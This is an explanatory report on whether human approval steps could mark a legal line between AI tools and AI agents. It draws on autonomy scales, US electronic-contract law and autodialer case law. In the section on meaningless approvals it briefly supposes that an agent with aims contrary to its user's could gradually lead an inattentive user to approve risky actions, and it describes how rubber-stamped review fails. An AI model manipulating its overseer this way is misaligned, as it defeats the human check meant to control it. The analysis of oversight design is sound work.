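# Human approval steps as a legal line between AI tools and AI agents

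## What an approval step is and why it might separate a tool from an agent

An approval step is a point at which software must stop until a person allows an action it has proposed. Developers build these steps into artificial intelligence (AI) systems because current models, once connected to other programs, can send emails, edit files, run code and spend money. Requiring approval can stop a mistake before it takes effect, and under some laws it also affects which rules apply. It remains an open question whether a law could go further and treat an AI system as a mere tool for as long as a person approves everything important it does.

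Suppose a company uses an AI model to pay its suppliers. The model reads an invoice, matches it with an order and fills in a payment form. In one version, the form goes to the bank only after a clerk presses "approve". In the other, the software sends it by itself. Both versions run the same model on the same invoices and may well produce the same payments. To switch from the first to the second, the company changes a setting and perhaps gives the software a bank password that only the clerk used to hold.

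A deployment is a model together with the software, permissions and settings someone uses it with, so the company has one model and two deployments. The version with the clerk is a tool, meaning software that produces information or proposals while a person decides on and authorises each consequential action. A consequential action is one with significant effects on people, money, rights or systems, especially one that is hard to reverse, such as a large bank transfer. The version without the clerk is an agent, meaning software that selects and carries out actions towards a goal without a person authorising each one. The two versions differ only in their configuration, so nobody could tell them apart by examining the model.

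Commercial products already offer the choice. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal on liability for harm that AI agents cause, describes the settings of two programming products. Anthropic's Claude Code may ask for approval before it edits files, runs commands or makes network requests, and users can attach "hooks" that allow an action, deny it or put the question to a person. OpenAI's Codex combines approval policies with a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what the program can reach. Everyday usage is looser than the definitions above. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* reserves "agent" for systems that pursue a goal and direct their own work, as opposed to assistants that respond to single questions, and on that usage a product can be an agent and still ask permission at every step. (Engineers also call the programs that an agent operates, such as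 a web browser, its "tools". That is a different sense of the word.)

### The approver on a scale of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) develops more fully the idea that configuration decides the matter. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and argues that developers can choose it separately from the agent's capability. To show this, it describes how an agent with the same model, programs, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) would behave at five levels of autonomy. It also distinguishes autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the programs an agent can use. For example, an agent that can only operate a calculator but runs all day with nobody watching has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

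Scales of this kind are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels for rating risk inside companies, traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. It also points to the levels of driving automation as proof that regulators can build on such a scale. Applied to the supplier payments, the five levels of Feng and colleagues might look like this:

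| Level | The user's role | How the payments might go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the payment round and calls on the agent for single jobs. If the agent suggests a payment, it waits for approval. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the invoices between them. The clerk can edit the plan or take over any payment. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the round and asks for the clerk's knowledge and preferences, such as which suppliers to pay first. |
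| 4 | Approver | The agent runs the round and contacts the clerk only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays. The clerk can read the log and press an emergency off-switch. |

The user is an approver at level 4 of the five-level scale, but an agent at level 1 also waits for approval before it acts on its own suggestions. The levels differ in how involved the user is before giving approval. The operator at level 1 has planned the work and knows why the payment is due, whereas the approver sees a finished proposal from a process that ran without them. The definition of a tool doesn't depend on this difference, so a level 4 agent would meet it if it really stopped before every consequential action. That is a concern because Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar if an agent can earn money by itself at level 5 and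 needs only a simple approval to do the same at level 4.

The scale's "user" can also be another AI system, so an approver could be software that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Legislators who want a human approver would have to specify that in the law.

### Proposals to confine AI to tools

Some writers want to keep AI on the tool side altogether. The suggestion goes back to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, his example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver, who does the driving. Karnofsky was thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and he considered AGI that acts by itself dangerous and unnecessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that a tool that powerful would raise similar problems of specification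 and safety.

The most developed current version comes from Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's long essay *Keep The Future Human*, would rule out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability, and would permit "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three, provided it is under meaningful human control. This means that people must be closely involved in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it. Where the system acts by itself, its developer must also guarantee limits on what it can do, ideally by giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. An approval step is an obvious way to keep key decisions with people, but it doesn't provide the probability of failure that the guarantee would ideally include.

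Aguirre has since restated the programme in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, which proposes purpose-built tools under human control, backed by liability, limits on access and external guardrails. The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* states the principle more permissively, saying that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI and keep the authority and capacity to override it. Read literally, that would let the company delegate all its payments to the software, as long as the company could still intervene.

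Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the line elsewhere. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they argue that risks to people grow as users cede more control. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can buy things for its owner, but it can also drain the account. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that retain some human control. Their scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, through models that choose among functions people have written, up to a model that writes and runs new code beyond preset constraints. They would rule out only the last, which they call "fully autonomous". The software that pays suppliers without the clerk would fall one level short of that if it used a fixed set of functions. Approval steps are not part of the scale's definitions.

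These authors all want a line that outsiders can check. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) asks for definitions "as crisp as possible" and practical verification and enforcement wherever a government prohibits something outright. Aguirre expects grey areas for the general-purpose systems already in use, which governments would manage rather than ban. Mitchell and colleagues call for clear levels and ways to verify that agents stay within their limits.

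A checkable line would also be useful in the grey areas, because money may depend on it. A policy brief from the think tank interface argues that responsibility for AI agents should move to developers when users have little control left. Its model is the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, under which liability passes from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. Under a similar rule for agents, the developer and the company in the example would both need to know which side of the threshold the payment software was on, preferably before anything went wrong.

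Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's model, programs or surroundings changed, although minor changes could go through faster. Software that changes every few weeks would need a lot of testing.

### The case for approval, and the main doubt

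An approval step is far simpler to check. An inspector who wants to know which version the company runs can submit a test invoice and watch whether money leaves the account before the clerk acts, or compare the bank's records with the log of approvals. The step is also easy to add, since many products already have the setting. And it works without any knowledge of the model's internals, which even developers understand only in part, provided that the surrounding software enforces the stop, for instance by keeping the bank password out of the model's reach. If the company merely instructs the model to ask before important payments, the safeguard depends on the model's judgement of what is important, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may be hard to get a model to judge this reliably.

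Approval also leaves an identifiable person responsible, with a name and a time in the log. But somebody would be answerable for a wrong payment even without an approval step. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that a California statute already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, and that responsibility under US law generally falls on the people and companies behind an agent. The approval step helps to establish who approved a particular payment and what was on the screen at the time. But it may also shift blame from the company that designed the process to the clerk who had a minute to look at the form.

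The main doubt about approval steps is that a person can click "approve" without making a decision. A clerk may approve four hundred forms in an afternoon without reading any, and the log will look the same as if the clerk had studied each one. Approval is attractive as a legal line because an inspector can observe the click, but the reason for having a person in the process is their judgement. Feng and colleagues leave open how designers can prevent meaningless approvals, and suggest that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually lead an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The quality of human review can be measured, and researchers have tested how well people review coding agents' requests. A law meant to secure judgement as well as a click would have to require meaningful human involvement, which is review by a person with the competence, information, time and authority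 to change the outcome.

### How a click and a decision come apart

Part of the problem is approval granularity, meaning how much one click covers. The clerk might approve a single payment, the plan for a week's payments, or everything the software does for the rest of the day. Batch approval is one sign-off for many separate proposed actions, as when the clerk ticks "select all" and releases two hundred payments. Standing approval is advance permission for all actions of a stated kind, as when the clerk sets the software to pay any invoice under $500 without further approval.

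Standing approval is the hardest kind to fit within the definition of a tool, because no person reviews the individual actions. Whether the deployment remains a tool depends on whether a $500 payment is consequential, and a thousand such payments surely are. *Acting with AI* proposes limiting such permissions by requiring an agent to describe its plan and obtain confirmation before any act that is irreversible, affects third parties, is financially significant or has legal consequences. On this view, a user who has told an agent to send replies by itself has not authorized it to invent and send defamatory claims about someone else.

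The rest of the problem is that reviewers may not pay attention. Rubber-stamping means approving something without examining it, as when the clerk presses "approve" before the invoice has loaded. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests, as when the clerk compares the account numbers on the first ten forms of the morning but has stopped by the hundredth. Automation bias means relying too much on an automated system's suggestions, as when the clerk notices an unfamiliar account number and assumes that the software must have checked it. Fewer requests might eliminate approval fatigue but would do less about automation bias, which can affect a rested clerk with a single form to review. A company that sets a quota of approvals per hour can also cause rubber-stamping in people who have neither fatigue nor automation bias.

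### Three legal uses of human review

The consequences of a worthless approval for a company depend on how a law uses human review. A law can make review part of a definition. The US statute on electronic signatures, as quoted by Baker McKenzie, defines an "electronic agent" partly by its acting "without review or action by an individual". A law can also make review a condition of an exemption, so that some rules no longer apply to a product if a person is in a position to check it. US medical-device law does roughly this for some software that advises clinicians. In both cases, review helps determine how the law classifies the system, so a company whose clerk approves blindly risks finding that its supposed tool was a regulated system all along.

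Finally, the law can require an approval step in a system that it regulates whether or not anyone reviews it. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most AI agents count as "AI systems" under the Act, whose definition covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy", and that the Act places oversight obligations on providers. Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets the phrase about autonomy as covering every agent from one that needs human confirmation for each action to one that needs none. The clerk's click would therefore not take the payment software outside the Act. Where the Act does require oversight, a company that neglected it would be in breach, but its system would stay in the same category.

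To treat deployments with human approval as tools, a law would have to make review part of a definition or a condition for an exemption, because a duty to review would not make a deployment a tool. Unlike a duty, a definition or exemption also rewards a company for having an approval step, which gives it a reason to keep the step even when the reviewer has stopped reading what they approve.

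## US contract law's definition of an electronic agent

Most US states already have a statute, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), that identifies software agents by the absence of human review. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for the states, issued it in 1999, and 49 states have adopted it, according to *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of AI shopping software. Congress followed in 2000 with the E-SIGN Act, codified as *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. A state that adopts UETA may apply it in place of E-SIGN's main section, so UETA's wording usually matters more.

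Older laws that required pen and paper had put electronic contracts in doubt. UETA's drafters wanted to remove that doubt and otherwise leave contract law unchanged. They also excluded bank payment systems, so the statute would govern the company's contracts with its suppliers but generally not the transfers it uses to pay them. A purchase is therefore a better test of the definition of "electronic agent" than a payment.

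### What the definition covers

Under UETA, an electronic agent is a computer program or similar automated means that someone uses independently to start an action, or to answer what another party sends or does, "in whole or in part, without review or action by an individual". Because the definition depends on how someone uses the program, the same model can be an electronic agent in one deployment and not in another.

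The words "in whole or in part" mean that a program can be an electronic agent without handling a whole transaction. Suppose a program finds a shop, accepts the website's terms of use and fills a basket, and its owner then places the order. The natural reading is that the program was an electronic agent when it accepted the terms but not when the owner ordered, so a program can still meet the definition for some steps when a person approves another.

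E-SIGN's version lacks UETA's comma after "in part", so the phrase could also be read as describing the review. The definition would then also cover an action that a person had reviewed only partly, for example by checking the price but not the quantity. A court might well ignore the missing comma.

Under E-SIGN, a program is an electronic agent only if human review or action is missing "at the time of the action or response". Permission given on Monday for a purchase on Friday would not count as review, and neither would reading the log on Saturday. Software that works under a standing approval is therefore an electronic agent.

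UETA does not contain those words, but the drafters' official comments support the same reading. In one example, a carmaker's computer orders parts whenever incoming data fall within pre-programmed parameters. The drafters count the computer as an electronic agent, even though a person must have chosen the parameters.

Neither law specifies how careful a review must be. The wording suggests that no review is necessary, since a program is an electronic agent only if it works without review *or* action by an individual. On a literal reading, a buyer who clicks "confirm" without looking has still acted, so the click alone would keep the software outside the definition.

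### One purchase with three kinds of approval

In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood imagine an AI shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. Suppose instead that the assistant correctly orders one mug from a shop whose website takes orders without staff. The buyer might confirm the final order, approve only a budget for kitchenware, or approve nothing and let the software buy what the kitchen needs.

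| | Buyer confirms the order | Buyer approves only a budget | Buyer approves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the buyer's software an electronic agent under E-SIGN? | Not for the order, but possibly for earlier steps | Yes, because nobody reviews the order when the software places it | Yes |
| And under UETA? | Same result | Yes, if a court follows the carmaker example | Yes |
| Is it an "automated transaction" under UETA? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
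| Who or what forms the contract? | The buyer and the shop's electronic agent | Two electronic agents | Two electronic agents |
| Does the contract bind the buyer? | Yes | Yes, if the order is attributable to the buyer | Yes, on the same condition |

The purchase is an automated transaction in every column because UETA applies that term whenever a person does not ordinarily review the acts or records of at least one side. In the drafters' example, a person orders from a bookseller whose website takes and confirms orders by machine, and the whole transaction counts as automated. The mug buyer's confirmation therefore affects whether the buyer's software is an electronic agent, but not whether the purchase is an automated transaction.

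### What follows from the label

Classifying software as an electronic agent does not subject it to any licence requirement, duty or ban. The main consequence is that its contracts are valid. Under UETA, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or with another electronic agent, and two electronic agents can do so even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. In their comment, the drafters reject the argument that a contract fails because no human intended it when it was made. They say the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms.

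Under a separate rule, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The other side may prove this in any manner, including by evidence from a security procedure. UETA's drafters give three examples in which a purchase order is attributable to a person: the person types their name on an emailed order, an employee types it with permission, or the person's computer is programmed to issue the order when stock data meet set conditions.

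Under E-SIGN, a contract does not lose its legal force merely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided that their action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Baker McKenzie points out that this leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. If someone installed software to compare prices and it bought a mug, they could argue that the purchase was not their act. The argument would concern what they had authorised the software to do, and whether anyone had reviewed the order would matter only as evidence of that authorisation.

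UETA distinguishes software whose actions a person reviews from software that acts without review, and it calls the second kind an "electronic agent." In their comment, however, the drafters describe an electronic agent as "a tool of that person" who employs it. They hold the user responsible because the employer of a tool generally answers for its results, since the tool has no will of its own. The law's "agent" is therefore legally a tool, even though it acts without the human approval that would make it a tool in this report's sense.

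The drafters based that reasoning on software that could work only within its preset programming. They foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and quoted a 1996 article on computers that learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves. They suggested that courts could then interpret the definition to recognise these new abilities. They did not suggest that users should stop being responsible for such software, though the analogy with a tool is weaker for a program whose choices neither its user nor its developer can fully predict.

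### When the software orders a hundred mugs

A chance to review does affect the outcome under UETA's rule on errors. An individual who makes a mistake while ordering through another person's electronic agent may avoid the effect of the order if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must give prompt notice, take reasonable steps to return the goods (or destroy them if told to), and must not have used or benefited from them. The parties cannot agree to drop the rule.

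A shop can protect itself with a confirmation screen that repeats the order before the customer sends it. The drafters wanted to encourage such safeguards. The shop only has to give the customer a chance to catch mistakes, whether or not the customer reads the screen.

The text of this rule gives little support for applying it to mistakes by the buyer's own software, though some commentators do so. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that people may avoid purchases by a shopping agent that gave them no chance to correct an error, and Stern and Greenwood read the rule in much the same way. But the rule covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, and the drafters' comment explains that this means the other party's agent. The drafters treat a mistake by an electronic agent as a system error, which other rules govern. If a buyer asks for one mug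 and the buyer's software orders a hundred without checking, no individual has made an error in dealing with the shop.

A buyer who confirms an order for 100 mugs without noticing the number has a better claim to the rule, because they made the mistake themselves on the shop's website. But the claim fails if the site offered a chance to correct the order. Stern and Greenwood add that a customer who could have corrected an error and didn't has arguably ratified the purchase, or adopted it as their own. An inattentive buyer who confirms an order can therefore be worse off than one who never saw it.

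*Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, from Consumer Reports, proposes using another part of UETA for the buyer who approved only a budget. If two parties agree on a security procedure to detect changes or errors and only one follows it, that party may escape the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Consumer Reports suggests that a consumer and a retailer could agree on a spending limit in this way.

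This part of the statute does cover mistakes by machines. In one of the drafters' examples, a buyer's computer changes an order for 100 widgets to 1,000. The provision would help the mug buyer only if the shop had agreed to check the limit but failed to. A budget that the buyer sets privately in an app would give the buyer no right against the shop under this provision.

A buyer without an agreed procedure has to rely on the general law of mistake, as does a buyer who approved nothing. As Stern and Greenwood summarise it, the mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and materially harm the mistaken party, and that party must not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable. A shop might have reason to suspect a mistake if a private household ordered 100 mugs. Stern and Greenwood leave open whether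 people accept the risk of such errors simply by using AI shopping software, and they describe the practical effect of UETA's error rules as largely untested.

Even so, the broad reading of the error rule has influenced products. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers use confirmation prompts, alerts and purchase limits to reduce the risk that users will undo transactions. It gives this as a reason why many shopping platforms still don't operate entirely independently. Providers can therefore have a reason to keep an approval step even though no statute requires one.

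### The proposed AI AGENT Act

A bill in Congress would instead define agents by authorisation. The AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, would give consumers a right to use AI agents of their choice on large online platforms. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where it is pending, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

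The draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office calls the software it covers a "custodial user agent". A user must have expressly authorised it to deal with a large platform on their behalf "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it has had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis, the bill as introduced keeps the term and the right to designate such an agent.

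The draft's definition does not depend on human review. If the mug shop were a large platform, its software could qualify whether or not a person approved each order. A budget would be one way to limit the software's scope. Software allowed to buy anything at any price might not qualify because its scope would be unlimited, but the lack of individual approvals would not matter.

This label would have far more effect than UETA's. Platforms would have to let the software act on the same terms as its user, but the software's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The software would have to keep real-time records and follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and users could not waive these duties. Buying 100 mugs for someone who asked for one would probably breach them. The user could also revoke the authorisation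 through a mechanism that promptly informs the platform. The draft relies on limits set beforehand and a power to stop the software later, rather than on approval for each purchase.

Davis Wright Tremaine sees the bill as a move towards treating agents as intermediaries rather than merely as automated tools. But the firm notes that the bill doesn't settle when an AI agent binds its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. The FTC could act against a provider whose software kept ordering too many mugs, but the buyer and the shop would still need UETA and the law of mistake to decide who pays for the mugs.

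### A short definition with little at stake

UETA shows that legislators can base a legal line on human review with a short phrase: "without review or action by an individual". But a buyer will normally owe the shop for the mug whether they confirm the purchase, set a budget or approve nothing. The line mainly affects who can undo a mistake, and even there the shop's confirmation screen may matter more than whether the buyer's software counts as an electronic agent.

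The low stakes also help explain how the drafters could leave "review" undefined. The label makes contracts enforceable and adds no burdens, so a business has little reason to have a clerk approve transactions just to avoid it. UETA's long use is therefore weak evidence that the same seven words would work in a law that made unreviewed software more expensive to run.

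## Debt collectors' click-to-dial systems and the US autodialer law

US telephone law gave businesses a much stronger reason to involve a person. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, a company generally needs a person's prior consent before it calls their mobile phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. Each call or text without consent can cost the company up to $1,500 in damages, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody, and class actions are common. Some debt collectors and telemarketers responded by paying people to click on each phone number before a machine dialled it. For several years, many courts decided whether a system was an autodialer by whether it needed that click.

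### How courts came to look for "human intervention"

The statute defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. When the law was passed, telemarketers called numbers at random or in sequence, which could tie up emergency lines. Later callers preferred to upload lists of real customers for a computer to dial. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which makes rules under the TCPA, extended the definition to some of the newer machines, including "predictive" dialers, which time calls for when staff are available to talk. The FCC reasoned that number generators might have become obsolete, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is an Autodialer (Part II)?* (2021).

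In 2015 the FCC went further and counted functions that equipment could gain through added software when deciding whether it was an autodialer. A federal appeals court struck down that ruling in 2018, partly because it seemed to make every smartphone an autodialer. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and other western states) held in *Marks v. Crunch San Diego* that a machine that automatically dials stored numbers is an autodialer even if it has no number generator. A case could then depend on whether the dialling was automatic.

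The phrase "human intervention" does not appear in the TCPA, as the defence lawyer Eric Troutman points out in *FACEBOOK IS OUT!*. Courts derived the human intervention test from the word "automatic". The *Marks* court accepted that someone must at least switch an autodialer on, so doing that could not by itself make the dialling manual. Another federal court in California had looked for human involvement at the time of the call and disregarded earlier work, such as entering the number. E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent similarly focuses on the time of the action.

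### One click, one call

LiveVox runs a calling platform for businesses such as debt collectors. One of its dialers, the Human Call Initiator (HCI), works as follows, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California described it in *Meier v. Allied Interstate, LLC* (2020):

1. The debt collector uploads phone numbers and customer records, chooses HCI from the available dialers and presses "play" to start the campaign.
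2. The software shows the numbers to a "clicker agent", a person whose job is to start calls.
3. The clicker clicks on a number, and LiveVox's servers dial it. Each click starts one call.
4. The servers detect whether a person or an answering machine has picked up.
5. If it is a person, the software passes the call to a "closer agent", a different worker, who does the talking.

When no closer is free, the clicker's screen shows no numbers, so the software also limits how fast the clicker can work.

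Richard Meier, who represented himself, sued the debt collector Allied Interstate over about 77 calls it made to one number between 23 April and 23 May 2018. Allied was trying to reach a Mr Chapman, whose debt the storage company Public Storage had hired it to collect. Meier said the number was his own mobile. Allied made all 77 calls with HCI, which it used for 10,000 or more calls a day.

The district court ruled for Allied without a trial. It accepted that a single click might seem minimal, but it considered the clicks together. Under the "one click, one call" model, someone had to keep clicking throughout the campaign as the calls were dialed. The court contrasted this with LiveVox's automated dialer, where the client pressed "play" once to start a whole series of calls, provided that closers had logged in. The court also cited eight earlier rulings that HCI was not an autodialer because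 of its clickers.

The court distinguished between pressing "play", which approves a whole list of calls at once, and clicking to approve each call. It required a separate human act for every call but did not ask whether the person had thought about whether to make the call.

### The automatic dialer on the same platform

Meier also argued that the system qualified because the TCPA covers equipment with the *capacity* to dial automatically. LiveVox's platform included an automatic dialer, which Allied used. To switch a campaign to it, Allied only had to stop the campaign, press "requeue", choose the other dialer from a drop-down menu, press "requeue" again and then press "play". It did not have to upload the numbers again.

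The district court agreed that switching required very little. But it decided that the relevant equipment was HCI and the database and call-routing software it used, not the whole platform. LiveVox had put the two dialers on separate servers, with separate software for sending out calls. HCI's server recognised requests only from the clickers' screen, and outsiders could not add software to it. HCI itself could not dial automatically unless someone rebuilt part of it. The court worried that counting the whole platform would make a great deal of equipment an autodialer merely because it shared a database with one. It added that Congress had not meant to punish companies that "take pains" to comply.

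Under this reasoning, a company benefits from building its approval step into separate equipment. The reasoning would help many AI products less. For example, some coding agents let the user turn off approval requests in a menu, so the same program runs with and without approval. A court applying this reasoning might well compare the menu to a switch and conclude that the product had the capacity to act by itself all along. A payment system whose software had no access to the bank password would be in a stronger position.

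### What the clicker decides

The best argument for counting the clicks as human intervention is that HCI could not be left to run by itself, because it made no calls unless the clickers kept clicking. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, accepted a similar argument in *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* in 2020. According to Financial Services Perspectives' *Eleventh Circuit Endorses Narrow Definition of TCPA Autodialer Creating Circuit Split* (2020), the court held that a system in which one employee clicks and another takes the call requires human intervention and so is not an autodialer. In a passage that Manatt quotes in *Circuit Split Continues*, the court compared the system to a smartphone, which nobody thinks dials automatically when its owner tells it to call a stored contact.

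The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a smartphone's owner chooses whom to call and then talks to them, and the clicker does neither. In HCI, the debt collector's list and the software select the numbers, and the clicker triggers the calls. A clicker could presumably skip a number, but a phone number alone gives them no reason to. The clicker's job also didn't include checking whether the number belonged to the right person. If the number in Meier's case was really his, 77 clicks had failed to reveal that Allied was calling the wrong person.

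Consumer groups made much the same objection in the Hilton case. The National Consumer Law Center's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2019) describes two dialing systems at Hilton, which sells timeshares. One called home phones automatically. The other called mobiles and differed only in that "clicking agents" pressed a button to send each number on a list to a dialer in another state. Hilton and the plaintiff disagreed about whether these workers had any discretion. The people Hilton called had the same experience either way, including dropped calls and waits for a salesperson. By the brief's count, Hilton made 15.9 million calls in six months, or about one a second around the clock.

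The National Consumer Law Center argued that Hilton had built the system deliberately to evade the TCPA. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Hilton Grand Vacations (2021) openly explained that companies could either risk lawsuits or use "more expensive, less efficient equipment that required human intervention", and that it had chosen the second. The consumer groups and the *Meier* court disagreed about how to classify similar conduct. The companies had complied if the law's purpose was to have a person involved in each call, but the clickers did little to serve the law if its purpose was to spare people mass calls they had not agreed to.

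The TCPA doesn't mention human review, and the word "automatic" gave American judges little reason to ask whether the person who clicked had exercised any judgement. European law on solely automated decisions, by contrast, discounts review that is merely symbolic.

### *Facebook v. Duguid* and the sixth footnote

The Supreme Court made most of this debate irrelevant on 1 April 2021. Noah Duguid had repeatedly received texts from Facebook about logins to an account he did not have. Facebook's system sent such texts automatically to stored numbers. The Court held unanimously that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers. Facebook's system did not, so it was not an autodialer, regardless of how little human involvement there was in sending the texts.

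The Court was concerned partly that a broader definition would cover virtually all modern mobile phones. Duguid had proposed to limit the definition by distinguishing automated from manual dialling. In footnote 6, which Troutman quotes, the Court replied that all devices require some human intervention, even if only to program a phone to answer texts. It declined to undertake "such a difficult line-drawing exercise around how much automation is too much".

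The footnote is a limited warning to anyone who wants to base a law on human approval. The Court declined to read a human-intervention test into a statute that did not contain one, but it did not hold that Congress could not write one. A law that listed the actions a person must approve would leave judges less to work out than a law that referred only to "human intervention", which would still require them to decide how much intervention is enough. Troutman, who welcomed the footnote on behalf of callers, had often complained that the test existed "solely in the eye of the beholder".

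A number generator is easier to define than human intervention, but callers had largely switched to dialing from lists. Nixon Peabody expected many telemarketers' systems, including predictive dialers, to fall outside the autodialer rule. Companies still had to follow other rules, such as those on recorded messages and do-not-call lists. The Congressional Research Service warned that Congress may have to keep amending a definition that refers to a specific technology if callers can avoid it by adopting new technology. A law on AI agents that named a particular kind of model or software would run the same risk.

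### Clicks in court after *Duguid*

Human involvement remained an issue in the cases for a time. In *Kuch v. PHH Mortgage*, in August 2021, a federal court in New York held that HCI might be an autodialer after all. According to TCPAWorld's *Click to Dial on the Ropes?*, a commentary by a defence lawyer, the ruling had more to do with the evidence than with the system. Neither side had discussed the significance of a number generator, and the court refused to hear a LiveVox witness whom the mortgage company had named too late. The company still won, because the court found that the plaintiff had consented to the calls.

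In *Pascal v. Concentra*, a California case from the end of that year, a company defended its use of a text-messaging service. Troutman Pepper (2021) reports that the company's evidence showed the service did not generate numbers and had the features courts had previously accepted as human intervention. Staff uploaded a list, wrote a message, scheduled it and activated the transmission. None of these steps required a separate act for each recipient. Under the reasoning in *Meier*, activating the transmission would look much more like pressing "play" than clicking.

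The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected Meier's appeal in *Meier v. Allied Interstate LLC* (January 2022), relying mainly on *Duguid*. Meier argued that LiveVox used a sequential number generator because it stored numbers in the order in which clients uploaded them. The judges replied that, on this reading, virtually any system that could store a list and dial from it would be an autodialer. Their second ground was that HCI "cannot function without a human agent clicking on phone numbers". The lower court had thought that switching to the automated dialer required very little, but the appeal judges emphasised that it took "no fewer than five steps". The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

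Gail Wofford had received hundreds of calls from the debt collector Portfolio Recovery Associates, which used a LiveVox system called PRA Manual Click. In January 2026, the judge in *Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, accepted a LiveVox executive's evidence that the system could not generate numbers and that a person had to launch every call. Wofford compared the underlying platform to a car that can go 120 miles an hour. The judge answered that LiveVox had fitted this car with a governor that held it to 60, and that what LiveVox's other products could do was irrelevant.

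In *NICE WIN!*, Troutman advises some caution about the ruling because Wofford had neither a lawyer nor an expert to examine the system. The judge also relied on the executive's 2021 statement because Wofford had no evidence that the system had changed since then. A court would need newer evidence about a frequently updated AI product.

### Florida's attempt to cover selection

A Florida law on sales calls came closer to addressing the difference between selecting and triggering. It restricted calls made with "an automated system for the selection *or* dialing of telephone numbers". In July 2021, three months after *Duguid*, an amendment allowed recipients of marketing calls and texts to sue. Burr & Forman's *Florida Enacts Significant Amendment to Telephone Solicitation Act* describes an "onslaught" of lawsuits. According to Mondaq's *Florida Significantly Narrows the FTSA*, plaintiffs'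 lawyers read "selection or dialing" to cover any system that could do either automatically, with or without a number generator.

On that reading, a human clicker would not have helped a telemarketer whose software chose the numbers. But the Florida Legislature's *An act relating to telephone solicitation* (2023) soon narrowed the law. It changed "or" to "and", so that an automated system must now both select and dial numbers to be covered, and it limited the restriction to unsolicited sales calls.

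The table applies each rule to three ways of making sales calls from a list. The results depend on the assumptions that the equipment has no number generator and that software "selects" a number when it takes the next one from the list. The Florida columns follow the statute's literal wording, which a court might read differently.

| How the calls are made | "Human intervention" test in *Meier* | After *Duguid* | Florida, "selection or dialing" | Florida, "selection and dialing" |
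|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person presses "play" and software calls the whole list | Autodialer | Not an autodialer | Covered | Covered |
| Software presents each number and a person clicks on it | Not an autodialer | Not an autodialer | Covered, because software selects | Not covered, if the click counts as dialling by a person |
| A person picks each number and software dials it | Not an autodialer | Not an autodialer | Covered, if the dialling counts as automated | Not covered, because a person selects |

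Only the older Florida wording clearly covers the clicker system. It may also cover the third system, in which a person actually chooses whom to call, so it is an imprecise way to protect human judgement. An AI agent with an approval step resembles the second system, because the agent selects the payment and the clerk triggers it. Under a law based only on who triggered an action, this would count as human control even if the clerk never considered the payment.

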